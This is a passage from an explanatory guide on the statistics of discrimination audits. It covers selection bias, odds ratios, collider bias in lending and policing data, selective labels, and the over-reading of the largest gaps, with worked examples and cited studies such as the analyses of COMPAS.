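| Refusal rate for similar men | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Gap against women, in points | 20 | −20 | 0 |
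| Women refused | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Women approved | 300 | 400 | 700 |

The average gap over all 1,000 women is zero. But two-thirds of the refused women wanted cars, so the average gap among refused women is (200 × 20 − 100 × 20) / 300, or 6.7 points against them. Among the approved women it is 2.9 points in their favour. An auditor who used complaints and a bank that used its list of satisfied customers could both measure the gaps correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

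The unfair cases that the first auditor finds are real. The bank refuses women who want car loans twice as often as similar men, so at least half of the 200 women it refused would have got the loan as men. But these cases don't show that the bank treats women worse than men overall. Men who want home-repair loans have an equally good complaint, and an auditor who examines only refused women won't see their cases.

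The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Write *a* for the chance that the bank refuses a woman with a given profile and *b* for the chance that it refuses a man with the same profile. Let E stand for an average over all the women's profiles. A profile supplies refused women in proportion to *a*, so the average among refused women has to weight each gap by *a*:

gap among refused women = E[*a*(*a* − *b*)] / E(*a*).

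Multiplying out the top gives E(*a*²) − E(*ab*). The variance of *a*, which measures how much the women's refusal rate differs between profiles, is E(*a*²) − E(*a*)². The covariance of *a* and *b*, which measures how far the two rates rise and fall together, is E(*ab*) − E(*a*)E(*b*). Substituting both gives

gap among refused women = E(*a*) − E(*b*) + [Var(*a*) − Cov(*a*, *b*)] / E(*a*).

The first part, E(*a*) − E(*b*), is the average gap the auditor wanted. The rest is the error from looking only at refused women. In the example, the variance is 0.01 and the covariance −0.01, so the error is 0.02 / 0.3, or 6.7 points. For approved women, the error is −0.02 divided by the approval rate of 0.7, which gives the 2.9 points in their favour.

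The error disappears if the women's refusal rate is the same at every profile, or if it is always, say, 10 points above the men's. It can also work in the bank's favour. Suppose the bank refuses 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men for one kind of loan, and 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men for another, with equal numbers of women applying for each. The average gap is again zero, but two-thirds of the refused women applied for the second kind, so the average gap among refused women is 3.3 points in their favour. An auditor can't tell whether starting from refusals overstates or understates discrimination against women without also looking at people the bank approved.

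### Reading both kinds of file

Sampling both refused and approved people solves the problem if the auditor also adjusts for the share of each group sampled. Suppose the auditor reads all 300 refused women's files and a random 70 of the 700 approved ones. The average gap over these 370 women is about 4.9 points against them, because refused women make up 81 per cent of the sample but only 30 per cent of applicants. The auditor then weights each case by 1 divided by its chance of selection. A refused woman counts once and an approved woman, who had a 1 in 10 chance, counts ten times, which brings the average gap back to zero.

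The weights can't correct an audit that included no approved files, because there are no approved cases to weight. Calculating them also requires knowing how cases entered the sample, which is hard when applicants or staff chose the cases. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) found that selection can invalidate comparisons of a model's performance across groups unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

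### Whom the method labels

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini's 2011 situation-testing method labels a woman as discriminated against only if the bank refused her and the gap among her neighbours is large enough. With enough neighbours to measure the gaps accurately, it would label the 200 women who were refused car loans but not the 300 who got them, even though all 500 faced the same unequal odds.

Auditing only rejected women makes sense for deciding who might be owed something, because a woman who got her loan lost nothing. But it is a poor way to measure how the bank behaves, because it selects women by the very decision being audited. Alvarez and Ruggieri avoid this in counterfactual situation testing by calculating the gap for every woman in the file, approved or rejected. At this bank they would find a gap of 20 points against each of the 500 women who wanted cars, assuming that their causal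 model changed nothing else about the women.

Examining everyone still gives a one-sided result if the auditor reports only the gaps against women. At this bank, half of all female applicants faced discrimination and half were favoured. Alvarez and Ruggieri show how to test for favouritism by using the same neighbours and counting a significant gap below zero as a case. They include this test only in their appendices, mainly as an illustration, because they find no clear account of favouritism in the legal literature. An auditor needs the reverse count even if no court would act on it. With 1,000 women and a 5 per cent significance level, chance alone would flag roughly 50 in each direction at a fair bank, so 50 cases against women mean little until the auditor knows how many there are in their favour.

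The reversed test still starts from women's profiles. If many men and hardly any women apply for farm loans, the test will leave out most of the bank's farm loan decisions. A full search for reverse cases therefore also treats each man as the complainant. Choosing cases by the size of their gaps creates a separate error, which the next section covers.

### Odds ratios

Sometimes the auditor has a batch of refused files and a batch of approved ones but doesn't know what share of all refusals and all approvals they represent. Medical researchers routinely work with samples like this in *case–control studies*, where they collect patients who have a disease, find people who don't, and compare how many in each group were exposed to some risk. The number of patients depends on how hard the researchers looked, so it can't be used to estimate how common the disease is.

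Suppose a bank receives applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men with similar finances, and refuses 200 of the women and 100 of the men. The auditor gets all the refused files and a tenth of the approved ones:

| | All applicants: women / men | Auditor's sample: women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 200 / 100 | 200 / 100 |
| Approved | 800 / 900 | 80 / 90 |
| Refusal rate | 20% / 10% | 71% / 53% |
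| Difference in refusal rates | 10 points | 19 points |
| Ratio of refusal rates | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The *odds* of refusal are the number refused divided by the number approved, and the *odds ratio* is the women's odds divided by the men's. Taking a tenth of the approved files multiplies both groups' odds by ten, so the ratio doesn't change. Differences and ratios of refusal rates can change. *A Unified Three-Stage Weighting Framework for Causal Inference and Mediation Analysis* (2026) explains that applying measures other than the odds ratio directly to case–control data is generally invalid, because the sampling distorts how common the outcome appears to be. Analysts can use these measures if they account for the sampling in the calculation, as with the weights above.

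*Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding, 2010) gives the exact condition. At a given profile, the sample has the same odds ratio as the population if a file's chance of entering the sample doesn't depend on the applicant's sex once the profile and decision are fixed, or doesn't depend on the decision once the profile and sex are fixed. An auditor can therefore oversample refusals, or oversample women, but has to be careful about sampling based on the combination of sex and decision.

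Complaints usually do depend on the combination. Suppose half of the 200 refused women complain but only a fifth of the 100 refused men, and a regulator compares these 120 people with the same 170 approved customers. The odds ratio is now (100 / 80) / (20 / 90), or 5.6 instead of 2.25. It is 2.5 times as high only because refused women were 2.5 times as likely to complain as refused men. From complaints alone, the regulator couldn't calculate an odds ratio.

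Didelez and colleagues warn that the analysis of a matched sample must take account of the variables used for matching. If an auditor picks an approved applicant with a similar income for each refused one, income has affected who entered the sample, so the auditor must compare people within income bands, even if women and men have the same incomes. In their medical example, a study of hormone replacement therapy and brief interruptions of the blood supply to the brain, the researchers matched healthy women to patients by age, so the analysis has to take account of age.

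If each pair is one woman and one man, and the bank decides each case separately, the odds ratio is roughly the number of pairs in which the bank refused only the woman divided by the number in which it refused only the man. At the two banks with 50 pairs, this gives 8 / 8 = 1 and 16 / 6 ≈ 2.7. The auditor doesn't need the pairs in which both people got the same decision, provided that the other two kinds of pair were equally likely to reach the auditor.

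An odds ratio of 2.25 doesn't mean that the bank refuses women 2.25 times as often as men, although the odds ratio is close to the ratio of refusal rates when refusals are rare. If the bank refuses 2 per cent of women and 1 per cent of men, the odds ratio is 2.02, but if it refuses 60 and 30 per cent, the odds ratio is 3.5. *Causal Inference under Outcome-Based Sampling with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the odds ratio is an upper limit on how many times being a woman multiplies the chance of refusal. Applied to lending, the conditions include that being a woman never helps an applicant and that the women who apply are no less likely than the men to be refused for other reasons. The bank that favours women who want loans for home repairs breaks the first condition. Its odds ratio is 2.7 for car loans and 0.4 for home repairs, and pooling the pairs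 would give exactly 1.

### Collider bias

Auditing only rejected or flagged people can also create a correlation between two causes of the decision that doesn't exist in the full population. Suppose a bank has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and half of each group has good credit. The bank refuses 10 per cent of the men with good credit and 50 per cent of the men without it. For women, both rates are 10 percentage points higher. Sex and credit are unrelated among all applicants, but 25 per cent of the refused women have good credit (100 of 400), compared with 17 per cent of the refused men (50 of 300), because the bank refused some of the women for their sex rather than their credit.

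Statisticians call a common effect of two causes a *collider*, because two arrows collide at it in a causal diagram. Choosing cases by a collider makes its causes appear related, an error called *collider bias*. Didelez and colleagues describe a medical example in which people with a certain risk factor and people with a certain disease are both more likely to appear in a database. Among the people in the database, the risk factor and the disease will usually be linked, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

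In lending, auditing only refused applicants can hide discrimination in appeals. Suppose a bank holds women to a higher standard than men, so the women it refuses have better credit on average than the men it refuses. A fair appeals officer would then reverse a larger share of the women's refusals. An officer who reverses the same share for both groups would look fair but may be biased against women.

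The best-known dispute about this concerns the police. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) discusses a 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer, which found racial bias in the use of non-lethal force by US police but no evidence of it in their use of lethal force. Critics objected that such studies depend on records of people the police had already stopped. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the Black people in the records will on average be less threatening. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

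| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| People the police see | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped on strong suspicion | 100 | 100 |
| Force used on them | 24 (24%) | 20 (20%) |
| Stopped on slight suspicion | 300 | 100 |
| Force used on them | 12 (4%) | 2 (2%) |
| Force used, as a share of all stops | 36 of 400 (9%) | 22 of 200 (11%) |

The police use force on Black people more often in both kinds of stop, and on 36 of every 1,000 they see, compared with 22. Yet an auditor who had only the stop records, without the level of suspicion, would report that officers treated Black people slightly better. *The role of collider bias in understanding statistics on racially biased policing* (2020) gives a similar example in which the bias disappears when the data include only people the police stopped.

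Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that if officers discriminate when choosing whom to investigate, records of those investigations give a biased estimate of discrimination in what officers do next. The usual method can then severely understate that discrimination or miss it altogether. They offer a correction, and upper and lower limits for cases where the data don't allow a single figure.

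The correction requires an estimate of who could have entered the records but didn't. Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, estimated this for arrests in Chicago and Seattle by comparing officers who make many arrests with officers who make few. An officer who arrests nearly everyone they could arrest leaves few people out, so the racial mix of that officer's arrests approximates the mix of everyone who could have been arrested. Black people made up 56 per cent of those arrested but only about 49 per cent of those who could have been. Correcting for this doubled the measured racial disparity in use of force.

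### Can anyone audit a later stage?

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) argues that selection at one stage does not always spoil an audit of the next. If it did, auditors could learn little from most official records. The paper's example is prosecutors, who decide whether to charge people whom the police have already arrested, perhaps for biased reasons. If prosecutors see only the incident report, one can ask how often they would charge the same arrested people if the reports described them, at random, as Black or as white. That is a sensible question about the prosecutors, whatever the police did earlier, and an auditor who has the same reports can try to answer it by comparing similar ones.

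The argument assumes *subset ignorability*, which roughly means that among arrested people with the same recorded facts, race is unrelated to anything else that would affect the decision to charge them. *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, a rejoinder in defence of Knox and colleagues, proves that this can hold only if the bias from selection and the bias from missing facts exactly cancel out. That would be a remarkable coincidence in policing, where officers choose whom to stop and then decide whether to use force, often based on things that nobody records.

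The assumption is more plausible when a second person decides from a file that the auditor can also read. An underwriter who works only from the bank's forms is in the prosecutor's position, so matching applicants on everything in the forms is a reasonable test of that underwriter. The test doesn't cover unequal treatment before the forms arrived, as with the incomplete loan files described earlier.

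### Matching on a consequence

Matching on a feature also selects people, because the auditor compares only those who share the same value. If race and the outcome both affect that feature, matching can cause collider bias even when the auditor examines everyone in the file.

*Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company that sets salaries with a model that uses race, education and suburb. Six employees have the same education. In suburb A, two white employees and one Black employee earn more than $50,000. In suburb B, one white employee and two Black employees earn less than that. Everyone in the same suburb is in the same salary band, so a test that changes only race finds no difference. Across both suburbs, however, two-thirds of the white employees earn more than $50,000, compared with one-third of the Black employees.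 Xu and colleagues regard the suburb as a collider because both race and salary affect where people live.

Their remedy is to match only on causes of the outcome. They prove that matching on all the direct causes is enough, that adding indirect causes does no harm, and that the auditor must leave out anything the outcome affects. They assume that a regulator has already specified which features are causes. The verdict in their example depends on that specification, because an employer who could show that living costs in suburb A justified higher pay would have a reason to keep suburb among the matched features. The swap test still correctly shows whether the model uses race directly, which is a narrower question.

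### Outcomes that nobody observes

A matched-pair audit compares the decisions made about two people, and the bank's files record every decision. It is harder to check whether those decisions were right, because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends them the money, and a court learns whether a defendant would offend on bail only if it grants bail. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem*, because one of the two possible decisions leaves the true outcome, or label, unknown.

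Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and 80 of each would repay. The bank approves 50 of the women, of whom 48 repay, and 70 of the men, of whom 64 repay. It has approved 60 per cent of the creditworthy women and 80 per cent of the creditworthy men. But the bank can't calculate these figures. In its records, everyone known to have repaid was approved, so it appears to have approved 100 per cent of the creditworthy people of both sexes.

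The approved women repaid more often than the approved men (96 per cent against 91), which suggests that the bank held women to a higher standard. This is weak evidence by itself, because the rates could also differ under the same standard if more of the approved women were well above it.

Lenders often build and test new models on past customers whose repayments they know, which the industry calls the "known good-bad" approach. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that this can be highly misleading, particularly about fairness, because the model will be used on everyone who applies. Court records can't show whether people denied bail would have reoffended if released, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that accuracy figures based on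 observed outcomes may be most inflated where mistakes matter most.

The problem is also common in the data sets that researchers use to test fairness methods. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 of them and found selection bias, of which selective labels are one form, in 85 per cent. It also tested how far this bias could distort various measures of fairness. Equal approval rates were least affected, and measures that compare how often predictions come true were most affected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that approval rates are safer because an auditor can calculate them without knowing who would have repaid. Comparing decisions within matched pairs has the same advantage.

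An auditor who does need the missing outcomes can estimate them in two ways. With reweighting, the auditor gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones, as with the approved women in the sample of 370. With extrapolation, the auditor fits a model of repayment to the approved applicants and uses it to predict whether the refused ones would have repaid. In tests by Coston and colleagues, models built with extrapolation could achieve smaller disparities between groups than those built with reweighting.

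Both ways assume that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features would repay equally often. That assumption fails if loan officers used facts that aren't in the file. Suppose two women have identical records, and the officer refuses the one who mentions that she is about to lose her job. A prediction of her repayment based on the other woman's will be too optimistic. A lender can avoid the assumption by approving a small random share of the people it would normally refuse and seeing who repays, though it has to accept losing some money.

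### Cases the model never flagged

When a model flags people for investigation, outcomes are missing for the people it doesn't flag. A benefits office that investigates only the claims its model flags learns how often the model was right about those claims, but nothing about the fraud it missed.

Suppose women and men each submit 100 fraudulent claims. A model flags 90 of the women's fraudulent claims and 10 of their honest ones, and 45 of the men's fraudulent claims and 5 of their honest ones. Investigators who check only the flagged claims will find the model right 90 per cent of the time for both sexes. They won't discover that it catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims by women but only 45 per cent of those by men.

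Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, measured this problem in a study of job advertisements, not discrimination. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn postings as remote work or not. In the tenth of postings where remote work was most common, it flagged 710 as remote, and employers had marked 660 of those (93 per cent) as remote. A reviewer who checked only flagged postings would have found few errors. But the model also missed 743 remote jobs in the same group, more than it found, and across all postings it missed 55 per cent of remote jobs.

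The model caught remote jobs when a short posting said so at the top, and missed them when a long posting mentioned it only once. Longer postings tended to be for better-paid jobs, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8 per cent more than similar ones it caught. As a result, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9 per cent more than others, when the corrected figure was about 15 per cent. Roughly two-thirds of the error came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed. More data would have made the wrong figure look more certain without correcting it. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the file, and the usual 95 per cent margin of error excluded the true figure in all of them.

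Farahat's remedy is to read a sample of both flagged and unflagged records. A simple random sample of unflagged records is inefficient because misses can be rare among them. In the tenth of postings where remote work was least common, only 44 of 3,536 unflagged postings were remote, so reading 100 would find about one. The auditor therefore groups the records by how likely the model is to flag them, samples from every group, reads more where misses are likely, and weights the results accordingly. A single reading may then represent 300 records, so one careless reading can noticeably change the answer.

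To guard against this, two readers, one of which can be a language model, judge each record under a written rule without seeing the outcome. When a person could see the salary in job postings, their judgments of which jobs were remote varied with pay about three times as steeply as when the salary was hidden. Farahat calls the difference suggestive, not conclusive, but it is one more reason to hide the bank's decision from anyone who reviews loan files.

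### Who should draw the sample

All these remedies assume that the cases were chosen in a known way by someone with no interest in the result. If a regulator asks the fair bank for eight matched pairs, the bank could hand over the eight genuine pairs in which it refused the White applicant. The bank that is unfair in both directions could supply a random sample of its female customers, which sounds reasonable, and the regulator would find a gap of 2.9 points in women's favour. Campaigners who collect cases through a public appeal get a sample skewed in the opposite direction, even if they are honest.

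The auditor, not the organisation under audit, should therefore draw the sample. In the audit Xu and colleagues describe, an independent agency tests a company's model on the agency's own cases. For past decisions, the auditor can ask a bank for a complete list of applications, including withdrawn and incomplete ones, and pick files from it at random before the bank knows which it will have to produce. Some files will be missing, and the auditor should report how many for each combination of sex and decision. If the bank can't find a fifth of the files for women it refused, it has in effect chosen part of the sample.

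A complete list of applications still leaves out people who never applied. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a firm whose reputation deters women from applying. Its hiring may look fair when an auditor compares the women it hired with the women who applied, because the firm's past conduct already determined who applied. They advise auditors to state which population they want to draw conclusions about, and say that the right choice depends on the purpose. If that population includes people a bank discouraged at the first telephone call, the auditor will have to send testers, since those people left no file to sample.

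## What goes wrong when the pairs with the largest gaps are picked out?

An auditor who examines every applicant, approved or refused, can still go wrong by reporting only the pairs with the largest gaps. Luck contributes to every measured gap, and it usually contributes most to the largest ones.

Suppose a language model scores loan applications from 0 to 1 and ignores the applicant's sex. An auditor submits each of 1,000 applications twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's. Because the model's scores vary from run to run, the gaps (the man's score minus the woman's) have a standard deviation of 0.10 around an average of zero. If the gaps follow a normal curve, the largest will be about 0.32 and the ten largest will average about 0.27. If the auditor published only those ten pairs, every figure would be accurate, but on a second run the expected gap in each pair would be zero and about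 half the pairs would favour the woman.

Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. A bigger audit makes it worse, because the largest of 100 such gaps is typically 0.25, while the largest of 10,000 is typically 0.39.

If some of the discrimination is real, the gap may not vanish on a second run. Suppose the true gaps also vary between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The largest of 1,000 measured gaps will then be about 0.46. On a retest, the gap for the same pair would be about 0.23, because only half of the variance in the measured gaps is real. The auditor would be right that the model treats this pair unequally, but would report about twice the true difference.

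The auditor can correct for this by estimating how large the largest gap would be if sex made no difference. The auditor tosses a coin for each pair to decide which score to call the woman's, records the largest gap, and repeats the process a thousand times. In the first example, the largest gap would exceed 0.39 only 5 per cent of the time, so the observed gap of 0.32 is unremarkable. If the auditor had chosen one pair in advance, a gap of 0.16 would have been enough to meet the same 5 per cent threshold.

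### Most of the alarms can be false

Running a significance test on each person doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 people at the 5 per cent level, the bank has mistreated 20 of them, and the test detects 80 per cent of such cases.

| | Mistreated | Not mistreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |

About three-quarters of the people flagged (49 of 65) were well treated. The test flags only 5 per cent of well-treated people, but they can still make up a much larger share of those flagged.

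A more sensitive test would help very little. The economists Kline and Walters (2021), in the *Supplement to “Reasonable Doubt”*, show that if a share π of cases involve discrimination and the test's level is α, the share of false alarms is at least

α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + π].

This share assumes that the test catches every real case. Even then, with α at 5 per cent and π at 2 per cent, 71 per cent of alarms are false, and the share approaches 100 per cent as real cases become rarer. A stricter significance level reduces the share but makes the test miss more real cases. If the auditor in the example used a 1 per cent level and a one-sided test, about 10 of 21 alarms would be false, but the test would find only 11 of the 20 people whom the bank mistreated.

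### Two people side by side

*Machine Bias*, ProPublica's 2016 news investigation of COMPAS, contains the best-known chosen pair in this field. COMPAS is a commercial program that courts use to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 when he shoplifted tools worth $86.35. Prater had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while Borden's record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

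The pair is a clear example of a wrong score and a good reason to ask how COMPAS works. It can't establish that race caused the difference, mainly because the two people are not a matched pair. They took items of similar value, but COMPAS risk scores don't take the current charge into account, according to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018). They also differ by 23 years in age, which the scores depend on heavily. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the effect of age from the lowest scores at each age. By their formula, age alone would put an 18-year-old about 1.1 points above a 41-year-old, on a raw scale that mostly runs from −3 to 1.

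The journalists also knew how each story ended. They had scores for more than 7,000 people, who can be combined into over 24 million pairs, and the pairs that they pictured contrast a low score for someone who reoffended with a higher score for someone who didn't. Pairs with the races reversed were available too. ProPublica's own figures make it possible to estimate how common each kind was:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
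|---|---|---|
| Didn't reoffend, but labelled higher risk | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Reoffended, but labelled lower risk | 47.7% | 28.0% |

If Black defendants who didn't reoffend are paired at random with white defendants who did, COMPAS was wrong about both people in 21 per cent of pairs (0.449 × 0.477). For white defendants who didn't reoffend and Black defendants who did, the figure is 7 per cent (0.235 × 0.280). A reporter arguing the opposite thesis could therefore also have found enough pairs to fill a page with photographs. The pictured kind of pair is three times as common, but only the table shows that, and these random pairs are not matched on age or criminal record either.

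ProPublica tried to allow for such differences with a regression that took account of criminal history, age and gender. It found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score for future crime of any kind. Most of the replies concern this group evidence. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, responded that a given score meant the same rate of reoffending for Black and white defendants, according to CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important data-processing mistake in the files that ProPublica had built to follow people for two years.

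Rudin and colleagues objected that the regression treated each extra year of age as having the same effect, when the effect appears to be larger among the young. Since age and race are correlated in these data, this error could have made race look important. When they subtracted the effect of age from the score and modeled the remainder, adding race hardly improved the predictions. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are fixed, but they called this a hypothesis. They had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, so the question remains open. Their objection weakens the regression more than it weakens the error rates in the table, which describe the outcomes whatever their cause.

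Rudin and colleagues point out that extreme scores may result from clerical errors. COMPAS uses 137 inputs, many of them typed in by hand. If 1 per cent of entries were wrong, about three-quarters of defendants would have at least one wrong entry. An auditor who sorts defendants by how strange their scores look will bring the worst of these errors to the top of the list. Rudin and colleagues name several people with serious records and very low scores, and suspect wrong or missing inputs, though they can't check. These cases were also hand-picked, so they suggest that such errors may occur but are weaker evidence of how often.

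### Six ways of choosing files

Bank examiners face the same problem when they can read only some of a lender's files and want those most likely to reveal discrimination. *Searching for an Optimal Strategy for Identifying Files to Review* (Dietrich, 2005) tested how well they can choose. It used 582 approved mortgages, 186 of them to Black or Hispanic borrowers, from one examination by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US bank regulator where Dietrich was an economist.

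A regression had found no significant effect of minority status on the price of these loans, so Dietrich assumed that nobody had been overcharged. Dietrich then had a computer pick minority borrowers at random and raise their annual percentage rates. Dietrich therefore knew who had been overcharged and could count how many of them each method found. The share of minority borrowers overcharged ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and the overcharge from 0.05 to 3 percentage points. Dietrich ran each of the 55 combinations of share and overcharge 100 times and averaged the results.

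Most of the six methods start by predicting each borrower's rate from facts such as the size of the loan and the borrower's income:

- *Absolute residuals* puts first the borrowers who paid the most above their predicted rate.
- *Relative residuals* compares that excess with the largest excess among borrowers of the other group who paid about the same rate.
- *Influence* adds minority status to the model and ranks borrowers by how much each one increases its estimated effect.
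- *Forward search* fits the model to the 50 most ordinary loans, then adds the others one at a time, leaving the oddest until last.
- *Tree* keeps dividing the loans into smaller and more uniform groups and looks for those that still stand out.
- *Matched pairs* flags a borrower if someone of the other group looked riskier but paid less.

The matched-pair method can't rank borrowers, but an examiner can make it stricter by matching on more features. The table shows the method's results when the computer had added one percentage point to the rates of about 177 of the 186 minority borrowers. The last column, which is not from Dietrich, shows what the same number of files drawn at random would contain on average.

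| Features matched | Files flagged | Overcharged borrowers found | Expected from random files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan as a share of the home's value | 475 | 161 | 144 |
| Also purpose, type of rate and sales channel | 297 | 108 | 90 |
| Also loan amount, income, available funds and predicted rate | 107 | 41 | 33 |

Loose matching found nine-tenths of the overcharged borrowers, but only by flagging four-fifths of all the borrowers in the file. Strict matching missed more than three-quarters of those overcharged. At every level of strictness, more than 60 per cent of the flagged borrowers had paid the right price, and the method did only slightly better than chance.

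An overcharge of one percentage point is large, about $1,600 a year on the average loan in this file. But rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.19 points, so overcharged borrowers were hard to distinguish from the many who paid high rates for ordinary reasons. *Masking* makes them even harder to find, because when a model is fitted to data that include many overcharged borrowers, their high rates raise its predictions and each of them looks less unusual.

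The other methods did somewhat better in this setting, but none did well. In the first 250 files, the methods that rank borrowers found between 83 and 142 of the 177, when random files would have contained 76. With overcharges of an eighth of a point, Dietrich judged all six about as good as random draws. That is a little harsh on the best of them. When the computer had overcharged only nine borrowers, the most successful method found 3.4 of them in its first 100 files, compared with 1.5 in random ones. Even so, drawing 100 files at random from the minority borrowers alone would have found about five. (Dietrich ranked everybody because the regulator's examiners don't assume that only minority borrowers can be overcharged.)

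Only very large overcharges stood out. When nine borrowers' rates were raised by 3 points, five of the six methods put at least eight of those borrowers in the first 100 files. An examiner reading those 100 files would still have gone through more than 90 from people who had not been overcharged.

Dietrich ranked matched pairs and forward search as generally the weakest methods and recommended that the regulator keep using absolute residuals, which are easy to understand. The results come from one lender's loans, so the ranking might differ elsewhere. Overcharged individuals would probably still be hard to find, because the overcharge is small relative to ordinary differences in price.

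An auditor could easily have detected that the lender overcharged minority borrowers as a group. Charging 95 per cent of them an extra point raises their average rate by 0.95 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages is only about 0.11 points. An auditor can therefore be nearly certain that a lender discriminates without knowing which borrowers it overcharged.

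### Testing the chosen cases again

The most direct remedy is to find cases in one set of data and confirm them in another. Before looking at any decisions, the auditor randomly divides the records into two halves, keeping repeat applications by the same person together. The auditor searches the first half freely and writes down the suspicious cases or patterns. They then test only these in the second half, with neighbours drawn from that half, and report only the second set of gaps. Since luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, the search doesn't inflate the reported gaps.

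If the auditor could retest the 65 people flagged in the earlier example with fresh data of the same quality, about 13 of the 16 real cases would be flagged again, along with 2 of the 49 false ones. Without fresh data, the auditor has to split the existing data. The chance of detecting a real case then falls from 80 to about 55 per cent in each half, so only 6 of the 20 mistreated people would be flagged in both halves, along with 2 or 3 people who were not mistreated. A single test on all the data at the 0.25 per cent significance level would produce as many false alarms but find 7 or 8 real cases. Splitting is therefore most useful for open-ended searches, where nobody could have listed the tests in advance.

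Fresh data are easy to collect from a language model. The auditor picks the pairs with the largest gaps, discards the original measurements, and runs each pair again. In the opening example, averaging ten new runs would reduce the standard deviation of a pair's gap from 0.10 to about 0.03, so a pair whose average gap was still 0.30 would be worth investigating. The new runs should also use different names, or the auditor may only confirm that the model reacts to one particular name.

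If the model is fixed, a pair found by an automated search tool doesn't need to be retested. A decision that changes with the applicant's recorded sex is a real effect, no matter how many cases the tool tried first.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

When there is only one set of data, the auditor can set a limit on the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged cases that are false. The usual method comes from a 1995 paper by the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg. The auditor calculates a *p*-value for each of *m* people, sorts them from smallest to largest, and chooses a rate *q*, such as 10 per cent. The *i*th smallest *p*-value passes if it is no larger than

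*q* × *i* / *m*.

The auditor goes through the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is within its limit, and flags that person and everyone before them. With 1,000 people and *q* at 10 per cent, the limit is 0.0001 for the smallest *p*-value, 0.0002 for the next, and so on. If the twelfth smallest is 0.0011, within its limit of 0.0012, and no later one is within its own limit, the auditor flags 12 people and can expect at most about one of them to be a false alarm.

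This protects the bank much better than testing everyone at the 5 per cent level, but it leaves more victims undetected. In the example with 20 mistreated people, an auditor who wanted no more than about a tenth of alarms to be false would find only about four of the 20.

The simplest form of the guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent. In situation testing, many women share the same neighbours, so one unusual group of men can produce many false alarms at once. The average rate across audits may still be acceptable, but the rate in a particular audit can be much higher.

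### Shrinking the gaps

An auditor who wants to know the size of a gap can pull each estimate towards the average, and pull harder when the measurements are noisier. If *m* is the average gap, *s*² the variance due to noise and *V* the variance of the true gaps, the corrected estimate is

*m* + [*V* / (*V* + *s*²)] × (measured gap − *m*).

The auditor can estimate *V* by subtracting *s*² from the variance of the measured gaps. Suppose the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 0.125 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. Then *V* is 0.0156 − 0.0100 = 0.0056, and the fraction is 0.0056 / 0.0156, or about 0.36. If the average gap is 0.02, a pair with a measured gap of 0.35 gets a corrected estimate of 0.02 + 0.36 × 0.33, or about 0.14. In the example at the start of this section, noise explains all the variation, so *V* is zero and the corrected estimate for every pair is the average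 gap.

The formula works best when the true gaps also follow a normal curve. If most employers treat everyone alike and a few discriminate heavily, it will shrink the estimated gaps for those few too much. An auditor then needs to know more about how discrimination is distributed than its average and variance.

### One employer, four applications

In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) estimated more of that distribution to judge single employers. They reanalysed three experiments with fictitious job applications, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's. In the two US experiments, each job received only four applications, often two from each group. An employer calling back both White applicants and neither Black one proves very little by itself, but the results from a thousand or more jobs show how common discrimination is and how much it varies.

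Researchers can measure the variation between employers because each employer received more than one application from the same group. If an employer calls back a White applicant with probability *p*, it calls back both of two White applicants with probability *p*². The share of employers that called both therefore estimates the average of *p*², and subtracting the square of the average *p* gives the variance of *p* between employers. Similar steps give the variance of the racial gap. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the average gap was 3 percentage points, but its standard deviation between jobs was about 8 points.

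Kline and Walters then asked how many employers must be discriminating. An invented example shows the reasoning. Sixty employers each received two White and two Black applications and called back two people:

| Who got a call | Employers | Most that could be ignoring race |
|---|---|---|
| Both White applicants | 30 | 5 |
| One of each | 25 | 20 |
| Both Black applicants | 5 | 5 |

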